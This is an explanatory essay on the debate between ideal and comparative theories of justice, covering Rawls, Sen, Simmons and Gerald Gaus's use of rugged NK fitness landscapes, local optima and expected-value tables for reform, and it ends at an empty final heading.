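# Rugged Normative Landscapes and Local Optima in the Pursuit of an Ideal

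## Why do political philosophers compare societies to a mountain range?

Political philosophers sometimes picture the possible ways of arranging a society as points in a mountain range. The height of a point represents how just that society would be, and the highest summit is the perfectly just society, or the ideal. Reform is then a kind of climb. Philosophers use this picture to debate whether people who want to make their own society more just must first work out what a perfectly just one would be like. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus gave the picture its fullest treatment in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), where he turned it into a formal model and used it to argue against steering reform by a distant ideal. The debate goes back to a distinction that John Rawls drew in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

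### Rawls's order of work

Rawls divided the theory of justice into two parts. Ideal theory aims to describe a perfectly just society. In his own version, Rawls asked which principles should govern a society's main institutions, assuming that nearly everyone complies with them and that economic and social conditions are good enough to sustain them. His answer, roughly, was that citizens should have equal basic rights and duties, and that inequalities should work to the advantage of the worst off. Non-ideal theory covers what makes societies more or less just, which reforms to pursue, and how to respond to injustice. In *Studies in Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, Berg (2015) offers a simpler contrast that also works outside politics, in which ideal theory is about the best version of something and non-ideal theory is about what to do when we do not have it.

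Rawls agreed that the problems of non-ideal theory are the pressing ones, but he thought ideal theory had to come first, calling it "the only basis for the systematic grasp of these more pressing problems." In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he added that non-ideal theory has no aim until somebody has identified the ideal. He also described non-ideal theory there as the study of how to reach a long-term goal, usually by gradual steps. The priority of ideal theory follows almost automatically from that description, since nobody can plan the steps toward a goal without having one. It does not follow from the wider description given above, so under that description Rawls's claim needs an argument.

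For a long time, the distinction between ideal and nonideal theory was little discussed. In *Ideal and Nonideal Theory*, Simmons (2010) found no more than a passing reference to it in either of the two largest recent books on Rawls, which were 585 and 550 pages long. By then, the debate had already picked up elsewhere, in the mid-2000s, with critical articles by Charles Mills, who thought that ideal theory drew attention away from actual oppression, and by the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen.

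Rawls gave the ideal at least two roles, which are easy to confuse. It serves as a benchmark, so that we judge existing institutions unjust to the extent that they depart from it without good reason. It also serves as a target that reformers hope to reach eventually. An ideal could play either role without the other, just as a runner can measure herself against a world record she has no hope of equaling, or head for a finish line that has no bearing on how well she runs. Neither role implies that we should implement the ideal immediately. Berg, who defends ideal theory, thinks it might be disastrous to put Rawls's two principles into practice now, and treats them as an ambitious long-term target. Barrett (2026), in *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory*, considers a third role for the ideal, as a gauge of which responses to injustice are appropriate, and doubts that we need it as a benchmark to judge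 societies.

### Sen's mountains

Sen criticized the use of an ideal society as a benchmark in a 2006 article, a 2008 lecture called *The Idea of Justice* and a 2009 book of the same title. In the lecture (Sen, 2008), he used the word "transcendental" for theories that try to identify a perfectly just society, and contrasted them with comparative theories, which rank the options that people actually face.

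Sen's main example was the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance. If the country closed that gap and left every other problem in place, it would still not be perfectly just, but it would be absurd to treat the two societies as much the same. A theorist who can only sort societies into "just" and "not just" has no way to distinguish them. Sen made the same point about the eighteenth-century opponents of slavery. A theory of the perfectly just society would have given them little support unless they had also taken on everything else wrong with their world.

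Sen argued that knowing Everest is the tallest mountain in the world is neither necessary nor especially helpful for finding out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley, since we can just measure those two. Likewise, someone who prefers a Picasso to a Dalí doesn't need a view about the perfect painting. We can also judge whether arrangement *x* is more just than arrangement *y* without considering a third arrangement *z* that is more just than both.

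Sen also rejected a possible reply from defenders of Rawls, that the ideal is useful because we can rank societies by how far they fall short of it. Suppose that one society censors its newspapers and another leaves its poorest members worse off than Rawls's principles allow. The ideal society does neither, but knowing this does not settle which failure is worse. Societies can depart from the ideal in several respects, and a description of the ideal does not include the weights for adding up the departures. Choosing those weights is already part of comparative theory. Sen therefore concluded that a theory of perfect justice is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing societies.

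A reviewer in La Vie des idées pointed out a weakness in the analogy, which is that everyone agrees on how to measure the height of a mountain but not on how to measure justice. This seems right, though it helps Rawls less than one might expect. It shows that comparative theorists need to supply a measure, but not that a description of perfect justice would provide one. Some of Sen's critics make a more modest claim than Rawls's, that thinking about perfect justice helps in building the measure by revealing considerations we would otherwise miss. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) rejects Sen's claim that theories of perfect justice are redundant, but accepts his practical advice that philosophers should spend more of their time on changes that would make things more just.

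### Height, distance and peaks

Sen's argument requires only the heights of mountains, but a climber also has to know where they stand, so the metaphor needs a horizontal dimension. Each point on the landscape is a social world, meaning a possible arrangement of a society's institutions, rules and background conditions. Its height is its justice score, a number that represents how just it is. The horizontal distance between two worlds is how much they differ in the features relevant to justice, regardless of their scores. Wiens (2017), in *The Tyranny of a Metaphor*, gives the example of three worlds that distribute resources through unregulated markets, markets combined with redistributive taxes, and central planning. The first is closer to the second than to the third. This compares only their institutions, so someone could accept it while holding any view about which of the three is the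 most just.

We can use both dimensions to draw the terrain. Carroll (2016), in *The False Promise of Ideal Guidance on the Target View*, lines up ten social worlds so that neighbors are similar, and puts peaks at the fourth, sixth and eighth, with the eighth the highest. The scores below are invented to fit this pattern.

| Social world | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
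| Justice score | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

A local optimum is a social world that scores higher than every world one small change away. Worlds 4, 6 and 8 are local optima. The global optimum is the world with the highest score, which here is world 8. In this debate, the global optimum is the ideal.

### Simmons's reply

Simmons, a philosopher at the University of Virginia, defended the ideal in its other role, as a target. He objected that Sen had asked about the heights of mountains, when non-ideal theory is supposed to find a route. Simmons wrote that the relative heights of two lesser peaks matter conclusively only if both lie on equally feasible paths to the highest one.

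The table illustrates his point. Suppose reformers live in world 5, which has a score of 4, and can make only one small change at a time. Both neighboring worlds are better than their own. If they choose the more just one, world 4, they gain three points but then stop, because worlds 3 and 5 are both worse. They are now four steps from the ideal, world 8, instead of three. Moving to world 6 would have gained them only two points but brought them closer to the ideal, so reformers who knew where the ideal was would have had a reason to take the smaller improvement.

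Sen's own example can illustrate this. Suppose that a perfectly just society would insure everyone through a single public scheme. A government that subsidized private insurance for the uninsured would make its country more just. But it would also strengthen an industry that has good reason to oppose the public scheme, and each small move toward that scheme might then leave some patients with worse cover. The country would be better off than before but further from the best it could achieve. The Niskanen Center's *Political idealism leads us astray* describes the comparative strategy as a "just go up" rule, with the danger that we could strand ourselves on a local optimum.

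Simmons concluded that starting on non-ideal theory without an ideal is "simply to dive blind" (quoted in Carroll). He did not ask for a complete map at the outset, since climbers can head for the Himalayas and choose between Everest and K2 when they get to India. But they must know a great deal about where the serious candidates are before they can endorse any path.

This example does not undermine Sen's claim about comparison. The reformers in world 5 can tell that world 4 is more just than world 6 without knowing anything about world 8. The example does refute the further idea that people who can always tell up from down will reach the top if they keep going up, but Sen did not hold that view in his lecture. He denied that a sequence of pairwise comparisons must lead to the perfectly just society, though for a different reason. He noted that comparisons are certain to identify a best option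 only when the ranking has no gaps or cycles and covers a finite number of options, and he expected rankings of justice to have lasting gaps. The ten worlds in the table meet his condition, so anybody who compared all of them would find world 8. The reformers miss it because they compare only neighboring worlds.

This suggests that Simmons's example establishes a little less than he wanted. The reformers need to look further ahead, but if they could see as far as world 8, they would choose the right direction even without knowing that it was the best possible world. To conclude that they must identify the ideal, Simmons also needs his view that the purpose of non-ideal theory is to bring us to perfect justice in the end. Not everyone shares that view. As Wiens mentions, one could say instead that the purpose is to keep societies away from the low ground, in which case a lesser peak is a good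 place to stop.

Pursuing the ideal can also require people to live in a worse society first. In the table, even a well-informed society moving from world 6 to the summit passes through world 7, where the score drops by a point before it rises. Gaus later used "the Choice" to name the conflict between fairly certain improvements close at hand and the pursuit of a much less certain ideal.

### Gaus's question

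Gaus began by granting Simmons's view that non-ideal theory should lead to perfect justice, and asked when getting there requires knowing where perfect justice lies. If the terrain has a single peak and slopes up to it from every side, every uphill step leads toward the summit, so reformers who can tell which of two neighboring worlds is more just will reach it without knowing where it is. This is known as a Mount Fuji landscape. Carroll says Sen assumed a single peak, which is hard to reconcile with the lecture, since Sen did not promise that his reformers would reach the top. But on such a landscape, Sen's comparative theory would be enough even for someone who shares Simmons's goal of perfect justice.

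So Simmons can be right only if the terrain has more than one peak, but it is much less clear that several peaks are enough. If the range has two or three broad summits, with slopes that climbers can read from far away, a map might be both useful and possible to draw. Climbers would badly need a map where the ground rises and falls at every step, but it is hard to see how they could get one.

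## What makes a landscape of possible societies rugged?

A landscape is rugged when similar societies differ greatly in how just they are. To explain when this happens, Gaus needed a model that worked for any view of justice, since Rawlsians, libertarians and socialists all have ideals they may have trouble reaching. He built it around what he called a perspective, a way of describing, comparing, predicting and scoring social worlds. A libertarian and a socialist who consider the same possible societies will therefore see different landscapes.

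### How a perspective scores a society

Gaus listed five elements of a perspective. Wiens splits one of them into three, and the resulting list of seven is easier to follow.

To score a society, a person needs evaluative standards, such as liberty, equality or welfare, and a view of how much each matters. She also has to decide which features of a society are relevant to justice. For Rawls, as Carroll explains, the standards are his two principles, and the relevant features are a country's political constitution and its main economic and social arrangements. For a "bleeding-heart libertarian," one of Gaus's examples, the relevant features include whether the rules permit budget deficits, tax increases and cuts to vital services.

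To judge how just a society is, we have to predict how it would work as well as know its features. Suppose its rules forbid deficits, tax increases and cuts to vital services. A bleeding-heart libertarian might like each rule, but a government that obeyed all of them could not respond when a recession reduced its revenue. Wiens gives the example of a society with equal incomes in which the state assigns people to jobs by force. To score it, we would have to estimate how well off people would be and how much force the state would need to keep them in their jobs.

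Once she has a description of the society and its likely consequences, she applies her weighted standards to give it a justice score. Gaus treated these scores as cardinal, meaning that a rise from 50 to 60 is as large as a rise from 60 to 70. Reformers could locate the peaks from a ranking alone, but they couldn't use it to work out how much justice they would lose by crossing a valley. Wiens considers this a strong assumption, and also objects that Gaus doesn't explain the reasoning behind the scores.

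### Distance and the two conditions

The remaining elements of a perspective determine each society's horizontal position. Someone who holds the perspective compares three societies at a time and judges which two are more alike. Many such judgments produce a similarity ordering, and a distance metric then assigns numbers to it. For most perspectives, two societies that differed only in which side of the road people drive on would occupy the same point, since that difference has no bearing on justice.

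Economists can often ignore this second dimension. A shopper can rank baskets of goods without considering how similar they are. But in 1929, when the economist Harold Hotelling studied where shops set up along a street, he had to include each option's position as well as its value. In *Political Philosophy as the Study of Complex Normative Systems*, a reply to commentators on his book, Gaus argued that reform is more like Hotelling's problem, because reformers have to move from a particular starting place.

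Gaus accepted that the distance between societies depends partly on values, since a perspective determines which features matter. But distance cannot depend on the scores themselves. If someone called societies similar because their scores were close, her landscape would be smooth by definition. A landscape is more rugged the less she can infer about the difference between two societies' scores from the small distance between them.

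According to Gaus, in *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, a theory that uses an ideal to guide reform has to combine two tasks, which are to identify the perfectly just society and to compare societies that fall short of it. He turned this into two conditions:

- **Social Realizations Condition.** The theory provides what we need to rank social worlds by how just they would be in operation.
- **Orientation Condition.** The theory's overall assessment of a social world has to take into account its distance from the ideal.

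Sen's comparative theory meets only the Social Realizations Condition. Gaus thought that an ideal theory must also meet the Orientation Condition, since otherwise its ideal would have no effect on what it recommends. People do talk about societies as closer to or further from an ideal, though often loosely. Gaus quotes the claim, on the back cover of Rawls's *Justice as Fairness* (2001), that American society had "moved further away from the idea of justice as fairness" since 1971. That could mean that the country had become less just, or that its institutions had come to look less like the ideal ones, which is the only sense that concerns the Orientation Condition.

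Stone (2020), in *Ideal Theory*, objected that no contemporary theory of justice fits this description. Stone thinks that even theories like Robert Nozick's libertarianism, which has a definite ideal in the minimal state, judge societies only by their distance from the ideal and have no separate measure of justice. Gaus had already said in his reply to commentators that he meant to model an interesting class of ideal theories, not all of them. His standard examples were Plato's *Republic*, Thomas More's *Utopia* and Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, which do little to answer Stone's point about contemporary theories. The objection matters less for the dispute between Sen and Simmons, since Simmons's argument needs both dimensions.

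### Kauffman's NK model

The model so far doesn't explain why similar societies would have very different scores. Gaus turned to biology for an explanation. *How to use Fitness Landscape Models* (Marks et al., 2019) traces the idea of a fitness landscape to the geneticist Sewall Wright. Each point on such a landscape is a possible combination of genes, and its height is how well an organism with those genes survives and reproduces. The biologist Stuart Kauffman later developed the NK model, a version with adjustable ruggedness. Gaus replaced genes with institutions and fitness with justice.

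In the NK model, a world has *N* features, each of which is either off (0) or on (1), so there are 2^*N* possible worlds. Every feature contributes something to the score. How much it contributes depends on its own setting and on the settings of *K* other features. The score of a world is the average of these contributions:

*F*(*s*) = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*

Here *s* represents the world as a string of zeros and ones, and each contribution *f*ᵢ depends on feature *i* and the *K* features linked to it. Modelers usually choose the values of these contributions at random to isolate the effect of the amount of interaction.

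Authors differ on how to count *K*. Gaus counted only the other features, so his *K* runs from 0 to *N* − 1. Nunns and Riehl (2025), in *Accessibility of Modified NK Fitness Landscapes*, count each feature among its own *K*, so for them *K* = 1 means no interaction. They also add the contributions instead of averaging them, which changes the heights of the peaks but not their locations.

On Gaus's count, *K* = 0 means that each feature has a better setting regardless of the others. Reformers can then improve the features one at a time, in any order, and keep raising the score until all *N* features have their better settings. The landscape therefore has a single peak, barring ties. Neighboring worlds also have similar scores, because changing one feature affects only that feature's contribution. If there are ten features, the other nine contributions stay the same.

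At the other extreme, *K* = *N* − 1, every contribution depends on every feature. Changing one feature replaces all ten contributions with new random values, so the new score is independent of the old one. Each world has *N* neighbors, one for each feature that could change. A world and its neighbors have *N* + 1 independent random scores, and each is equally likely to be the highest, so the chance that a given world is a local optimum is 1/(*N* + 1). Since there are 2^*N* worlds, the expected number of local optima is 2^*N*/(*N* + 1). For ten features this is 1,024/11, or about 93. For twenty features it is almost 50,000.

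Intermediate values of *K* give intermediate degrees of ruggedness. With ten features and *K* = 3, changing one feature affects four contributions on average and leaves six unchanged, so a world's score still partly predicts its neighbors' scores. In *A General Theory of Adaptive Walks* (1987), Kauffman and Simon Levin concluded that strong interactions among genes guarantee a very rugged landscape, with "many peaks, ridges and valleys."

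### Three reforms, with and without interaction

An example shows how interaction can create a second peak. Suppose a country is considering three changes to how it treats people with severe mental illness. It could close its large psychiatric hospitals, pay for local clinics, and provide a disability income. The codes in the table show which changes it has made, in that order, so 000 is the country as it stands and 111 is the ideal. Both sets of scores are invented.

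| Changes made | Code | Score without interaction | Score with interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 000 | 50 | 50 |
| Hospitals closed | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Clinics opened | 010 | 65 | 45 |
| Disability income | 001 | 75 | 60 |
| Hospitals closed, clinics opened | 110 | 75 | 55 |
| Hospitals closed, disability income | 101 | 85 | 50 |
| Clinics opened, disability income | 011 | 90 | 45 |
| All three | 111 | 100 | 100 |

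If the changes don't interact, closing the hospitals always adds 10 points, the clinics add 15 and the disability income adds 25. The country can then make the changes in any order and go from 50 to 100 without its score ever falling.

When the changes interact, closing the hospitals does harm if patients have nowhere else to go. Opening clinics also does harm while the hospitals stay open, because the same budget has to support both. Together, the two changes are an improvement. Reformers who start at 000 and accept only improvements will introduce the disability income, reach a score of 60, and stop there. From 001 they could move closer to the ideal by closing the hospitals, which would lower the score to 50, or by opening the clinics, which would lower it to 45. Either change would leave them one change away from a score of 100.

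The second peak exists because the better setting of one feature depends on another. Interaction without such a reversal would not create a second peak. Suppose that two reforms raise a score from 50 to 60 when a country adopts either of them alone, and to 100 when it adopts both. They interact strongly, but each is always an improvement, so the landscape has one peak. The distinction matters for evidence about real institutions because it is much easier to show that two rules affect each other than to show that one of them does good or harm depending on the other.

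Where reformers begin also matters. A country that has only closed its hospitals scores 40. Its best next step is to open clinics, which raises the score to 55, and the step after that takes it to the ideal. It therefore ends up better off than the country that started with 50. A country that always takes the best available step will reach 111 from every starting point in the table except 000 and 001.

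Nunns and Riehl studied the same issue on a much larger scale. They simulated landscapes with up to 20 features and measured how often an uphill path leads from a randomly chosen starting point to the highest peak, averaging over 3,000 landscapes for each setting. In one variant of the NK model, they gave each group of interacting features a favored configuration, and the group's contribution tended to fall as it moved away from that configuration. The stronger this tendency was, the more often an uphill path to the top existed, even on landscapes with many local optima. Although they were studying evolution, and reformers may not choose an uphill path even when one exists, their result suggests that counting peaks is a poor way to estimate how likely a society is to get stuck. Institutions may well have favored configurations too, since people often design them to fit together.

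### Markets, bureaucracies and votes

Gaus's own example uses institutions with three settings instead of two. He imagined a society that makes decisions in four domains: public goods, private goods, the distribution of income, and the distribution of employment. In each domain it can rely on a market (M), a bureaucracy (B) or a democratic vote (D). This gives 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) possible social worlds. Ten domains would give 59,049.

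The society is now at BMMM, where a bureaucracy provides public goods and markets handle everything else. Gaus scored its justice from a market socialist's perspective, whose ideal is DMDD. In that world, people vote on public goods, incomes and employment, while a market supplies private goods. The table shows part of the perspective's similarity ordering from left to right, and the number of domains in which each world differs from the ideal.

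| Social world | BMBM | BMMM (now) | DMMM | DMBM | DMDD (ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice score | 60 | 50 | 40 | uncertain | 100 |
| Domains that differ from the ideal | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

If the society put public goods to a vote, it would move to DMMM and look more like the ideal. But markets would still distribute income, and Gaus noted that many social democrats, including Rawls, believe that great wealth corrupts democracy. The rich might gain more control over public goods than they have now, and the score would fall to 40. If a bureaucracy distributed incomes instead, the society would move to BMBM. Incomes might become fairer, which would raise the score to 60, but a powerful class of officials would take the society further from the ideal of self-government.

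BMMM and BMBM each differ from the ideal in three domains, so the count in the last row does not show that BMBM is further away. BMBM counts as a step away only because this perspective treats bureaucratic control of incomes as less like democratic control than a market is, and another socialist could reasonably disagree. Gaus mentioned an alternative ordering on which BMBM is a step toward the ideal. The shape of the landscape therefore depends on both the list of institutions and a judgment about which differences between them are large. People who order the institutions differently may no longer see the same obstacles.

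The example is also too incomplete to show that the society would get stuck. If neighbors are worlds that differ in one domain, BMMM has eight neighbors, and Gaus scored only two of them. He also left uncertain the score of DMBM, which is one change away from BMBM. If that score were 70, reformers could climb from 50 to 60 to 70 and end up closer to the ideal than they started. The example does show that the change with the best immediate result can differ from the change that makes a society look more like the ideal.

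### Why an ideal is useful only on moderately rugged ground

Reformers can do without an ideal on a Mount Fuji landscape. Gaus argued that an ideal becomes more useful as the landscape gets more rugged, but only up to a point.

Gaus (2019), in *What Might Democratic Self-Governance in a Complex Social World Look Like?*, described the extreme case of ruggedness with a chart of 24 institutional schemes, ordered by similarity, in which the value of each scheme has no relation to the value of the next. Scheme 10 is attractive and scheme 11 is dire, so reformers who aim for scheme 10 and get one detail wrong could end up worse off than when they started. Gaus concluded that only someone who knew every scheme perfectly, and could perfectly implement the one she wanted, could steer such a society, while everyone else would be moving at random.

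In these conditions an ideal gives very little guidance. A society that closely resembles the ideal is no more likely to be just than one that does not resemble it at all, so partial progress toward the ideal is worth nothing. Reformers would have to get every detail right. They would also have to identify the ideal exactly, since a small mistake in describing it could be as bad as a large one. In Wiens's reconstruction of the argument, the ideal would be useful only to people who could make maximally precise and accurate judgments of justice.

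An ideal can therefore help only on a moderately rugged landscape. There, similar societies tend to have similar scores, so reformers can judge with some confidence which nearby changes would be improvements. A slightly wrong description of the ideal may still point to a very just society. But a series of improvements can lead to a lesser peak, which gives reformers a reason to locate the highest one. In the NK model, moderately rugged landscapes cover the broad range of cases in which *K* is high enough to produce several peaks but well below *N* − 1.

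Simmons has to assume that the landscape is moderately rugged, because only then would reformers need an ideal to navigate it. It does not follow that real societies form such a landscape, or that anyone could locate the ideal on it if they did.

### Do real institutions interact this way?

One argument that smooth landscapes are rare relies only on counting. Carroll reports a calculation by the social scientist Scott Page about 14 houses of different values arranged along a line. Of about 87 billion possible orders, only 8,192 have a single peak, or roughly one in ten million. (In a single-peaked order, values fall steadily on both sides of the best house. Each of the other 13 houses can go on either side, which gives 2^13, or 8,192, orders.) Carroll infers that a single peak is even less likely for justice, since there are far more possible societies than houses. But the calculation treats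 every order as equally likely, and because a random order is maximally rugged, this assumes most of the ruggedness it is supposed to show. A perspective puts similar things next to each other, so if similar houses tend to have similar values, single peaks will be more common than the calculation suggests.

A better argument from Gaus is that people respond to all of a society's rules at once, and to each other's responses, so the result is not the sum of what each rule would do alone. His 2019 article gives the example of a strict ban on squatting in cities. The ban's effects depend on zoning, care for homeless people, mental health facilities, family structures and freedom of movement, as well as on conditions such as unemployment and investment in real estate. The ban might move people indoors in a city with plenty of shelter beds, but only onto the street in a city without them.

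In his reply to commentators, Gaus also cited fieldwork by the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom as evidence that his model was not a "just-so" story. The Ostroms studied how real communities provide public services and manage shared resources such as irrigation water. Elinor Ostrom concluded that institutions consist of many rules that depend strongly on each other and on their environment, and that changing any one of these variables "may lead to very different outcomes." Ostrom (2011), in *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, similarly wrote that many visible differences between institutions can result from how a common set of variables combine. Gaus also quoted Vincent Ostrom's remark that people can never observe the "whole picture" of such complex relationships. This remark seems more relevant to how much reformers can know than to the shape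 of the landscape.

The Ostroms' work is good evidence that *K* is greater than zero, but weaker evidence that the landscape has several peaks. A rule can have very different effects in different settings and still be an improvement in all of them, as when two reforms each help alone but help more together. The fieldwork also concerned particular institutions and what they achieved, whereas Gaus's model is about the justice of whole societies. Elinor Ostrom's framework identifies the variables a researcher should consider and the general relations among them, but it does not provide a value for *K* and was not meant to.

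The closest Gaus came to evidence of a reversal is a footnote on minimum wage laws in the 2019 article. From a review of several studies, he reported that these laws tend to reduce employment but sometimes have no effect or even increase it. If local conditions explain the difference, the same reform can help in one setting and do harm in another, as a second peak requires. But studies can also disagree because the effect is hard to measure, and employment is only one of the things a justice score would have to take into account.

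Gaus was impatient with philosophers who dismissed the landscape as a metaphor. He compared it to game theory, which grew out of thinking about conflict as a board game and kept words such as "player" and "move," but now defines them mathematically. He was right that "peak" and "ruggedness" have exact meanings once someone has specified the features, their links and the scores, but we lack these specifications for actual societies. We can calculate what follows from a given amount of interaction between features, but we have to judge from examples how much interaction there is.

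Interactions could also be concentrated within separate parts of a society. Gaus considered a set of 25 rules in groups of ten, five and ten, with strong interactions within each group and weak ones between groups. If each rule is either in force or not, there are more than 33 million combinations. But if the groups were completely independent, reformers could find the best version of each one separately and would have to compare only 2,080 possibilities (1,024 + 32 + 1,024). The social scientist Herbert Simon argued that complex systems must have roughly this structure to evolve. If every change in an animal's speed altered all its other traits, its species could not gradually become better adapted.

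Gaus doubted that this would help reformers much. A single group of rules might still be highly complex, and a society cannot try out a thousand versions of its laws on its citizens, as a species can with its offspring. He also thought that human systems become less separable as they develop. His example was the jet engine, which originally had one moving part, now has more than 22,000, and depends on other complex systems such as alloy production and computing. His point about experiments is convincing, but the jet engine seems to me a poor example, because engineers gradually made it far better while making it more complex.

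Evidence of very strong interaction would also weaken Gaus's argument. As *K* rises, the justice of similar societies becomes less correlated, and eventually reformers cannot trust even small changes to be improvements. That would undermine the local improvements Gaus contrasted with the pursuit of an ideal as much as it would undermine ideal theory. His argument needs enough interaction to create several peaks, but not so much that people cannot judge how just societies similar to their own would be. The squatting example and the Ostroms' fieldwork are compatible with that amount of interaction, but also with considerably less or more.

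## Must reformers choose between local improvement and the ideal?

If real institutions interact to roughly the intermediate degree that Gaus had in mind, reformers will sometimes find that the best change within reach would make their society more just but less like the ideal. They can make that change, or forgo it to pursue a world that they believe would be far better but know far less about. Gaus called this the Choice, and wrote that people guided by an ideal "often must choose between relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" and the pursuit of a considerably less certain ideal.

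The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) presents the Choice as a problem that remains even when people agree on an ideal, and a lone reformer with unlimited power would face it too. Most of Gaus's critics accept that local improvement and the ideal can conflict, but they dispute how often this happens and whether someone who cares about an ideal must then favor it over local improvement.

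### The argument step by step

Gaus's reply to his commentators and Wiens's reconstruction of the book make it possible to state the argument as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Moderate ruggedness: the landscape has several peaks, but similar social worlds usually have similar justice scores.
2. The neighborhood constraint: people can judge with some confidence how worlds similar to their own would work, but not how very different worlds would work.
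3. A distant ideal: the ideal lies outside the neighborhood, which is the set of worlds that people can judge with some confidence.
4. Guidance: an ideal theory gives useful guidance only if it sometimes recommends passing up a local improvement in order to get closer to the ideal.
5. The Choice: people who use an ideal to guide reform must therefore sometimes give up a fairly certain improvement for the sake of a much less certain ideal.

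Gaus described the Choice as an "analytic result." He thought critics could dispute his assumptions or deny that they apply to real societies, but that the Choice was almost inevitable given those assumptions.

Part of this is mathematical. In an NK model without interaction, every improvement is also a step toward the ideal. With maximum interaction, the scores of a world's neighbors are random. If a society has ten features and five already match the ideal, five of its neighbors are closer to the ideal and five are further away, so there is a 50 percent chance that the best neighbor is further away. Moderately rugged landscapes presumably fall between these extremes. Over a long route, even a modest chance of conflict at each step makes at least one conflict likely. If each of ten steps toward the ideal had an independent one-in-five chance of lowering the score, a society would have only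 about an 11 percent chance of avoiding any drop.

But the mathematics does not show that any particular society faces the Choice now. In the earlier example of mental health reform, the landscape had two peaks, yet a country that had only closed its hospitals could reach the ideal by taking the best available step each time. Whether real societies form a moderately rugged landscape is an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it.

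The neighborhood constraint is also an empirical claim about what people can know. *The Tyranny—or the Democracy—of the Ideal?*, by Neufeld and Watson, quotes a passage from the book in which Gaus wrote that people know much more about the justice of nearby worlds than of remote ones. He thought this was because social science has mostly studied institutions that people have lived under. He wrote "Hmm" when he tried to imagine how a society would work if the market determined public goods, a bureaucracy distributed private goods, voters set incomes and the market allocated jobs.

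This is hard to deny as a general tendency, but people can learn about a very different society if it already exists. A country without public health insurance can study countries that have had it for decades, including ones that differ from it in many other ways. Gaus could reply that when institutions interact, a scheme that works abroad may work quite differently at home. That is a good reason to be cautious about borrowing a single institution, but the foreign evidence still has some value.

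The distance to the ideal depends on whose ideal it is. Some people would regard their country as fully just if it made two or three familiar changes, and they can judge the result about as well as they can judge any reform. Gaus was willing to leave them out of his argument because, as Neufeld and Watson explain, he thought ideal theory did nothing distinctive when the ideal was already in the neighborhood. His targets were people whose ideal would require institutions that nobody has tried in combination.

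The guidance premise is a claim about what it takes for an ideal to affect anyone's decisions. Unlike the other premises, it is not one that mathematics or fieldwork could settle.

### When is the longer route worth taking?

Gaus's imaginary market socialist lives in a society that he scores at 50. The local reform would raise the score to 60, and the first step toward her ideal would lower it to 40, but the ideal itself would score 100. Gaus didn't say how long each condition would last, so suppose she looks ahead ten periods of perhaps five years each.

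The local reform gives her society a score of 60 in every period, for a total of 600. The route to the ideal gives it 40 for three periods. If the attempt succeeds, the society then scores 100 for the other seven, and the total is 820 (120 + 700). Let *p* be the probability of success and *F* the total if the attempt fails. The expected total for the longer route is 820*p* + *F*(1 − *p*), which is more than 600 when

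*p* > (600 − *F*) / (820 − *F*)

The answer depends heavily on what failure would be like.

| If the attempt fails | Total over ten periods (*F*) | The route pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| The society returns to 50 after three periods | 470 | 0.37 |
| The society stays at 40 | 400 | 0.48 |
| The society falls to 10 after three periods | 190 | 0.65 |
| Reformers see the failure after one period, spend the next at 50, then adopt the local reform | 570 | 0.12 |

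In the last row, the attempt is worth making even if it will probably fail, because reformers lose only 30 points by finding out. The other rows are more likely to apply to reformers who have to dismantle an institution permanently, or who will have made powerful enemies by the time they learn they were wrong.

The results also depend on timing. If the hard stretch lasted six periods instead of three, and failure still returned the society to 50, success would have to be more than 80 percent likely. If the hard stretch lasted three periods but the reformer looked twenty periods ahead, 27 percent would be enough. The size of the local improvement matters too, which is why Gaus's parenthetical "perhaps large" is important. Had the reform raised the score only to 52, the threshold in the first row would fall from 0.37 to 0.14. People in a very unjust society who can make only minor local improvements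 have much less to lose by pursuing the ideal.

These figures depend on two assumptions. The first is that justice scores are cardinal, so they can be meaningfully added and averaged. The second is that a gain in one period can make up for a loss in another, even though some of the people who live under a justice score of 40 will not live to see the ideal. Someone who thinks it wrong to impose injustice on one generation for the benefit of the next will want much better odds than the break-even point, and may refuse the longer route at any odds.

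### Why the odds may be unknown

Gaus thought useful probabilities were mostly available only inside the neighborhood, so he would not have wanted reformers to look up their own *p* for a distant world in a table like this one. In his reply to commentators, he described the pursuit of an ideal as an exercise in "Knightian uncertainty," after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks, to which people can assign probabilities, from uncertainties, to which they cannot. Nobody can give odds for an economy in which citizens vote on one another's incomes, as a casino can for a bet on a roulette wheel, because nobody has watched a series of such economies succeed or fail.

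Gaus's analogy was a manufacturer looking for a better version of a product. Telling her to list all possible versions and pick the best wouldn't help, because she can't value most of them and doesn't yet have blueprints for many. A sensible manufacturer has most of her research teams make small changes to the current product, keep the changes that help, and build on those. This can leave her with a product that no small change would improve, as happened to the Sony teams perfecting the Betamax video recorder. She may therefore also have a few teams work on something more radical, such as laser discs. Decisions about the radical projects, he said, rest on "hunches, hopes and dreams." Ideal theorists, unlike the manufacturer, believe they already have the blueprint for an excellent product and are only waiting for the parts, such as more public-spirited citizens.

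In the socialist's case, *p* combines at least three uncertain predictions: that her society can complete the route, that the new institutions will work as she expects, and that the result will be as just as she now thinks. If each were 70 percent likely and independent of the others, *p* would be about 0.34, which is too low even if failure only returns the society to 50. Gaus also noted that it is odd to be confident about the ideal but unsure about a world on the way to it. If we can't predict how a society halfway there would function, it is hard to see how we could do so for the ideal. He expected reformers who got halfway to revise their view of the ideal drastically.

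Someone who has no idea what *p* is can't say whether it is above or below 0.37, so she can't conclude that the longer route is a bad bet. Gaus needs a further principle for choosing without knowing *p*. One candidate is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which favors the local reform, since 60 is better than anything a failed attempt would bring. But followed strictly, that principle would also stop the manufacturer from funding her laser disc team. Wiens concludes more cautiously and, I think, more accurately that the advice to pursue the ideal carries a considerable burden of proof, because it asks people to give up sure improvements for a search that may prove futile.

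### Can reformers pursue both?

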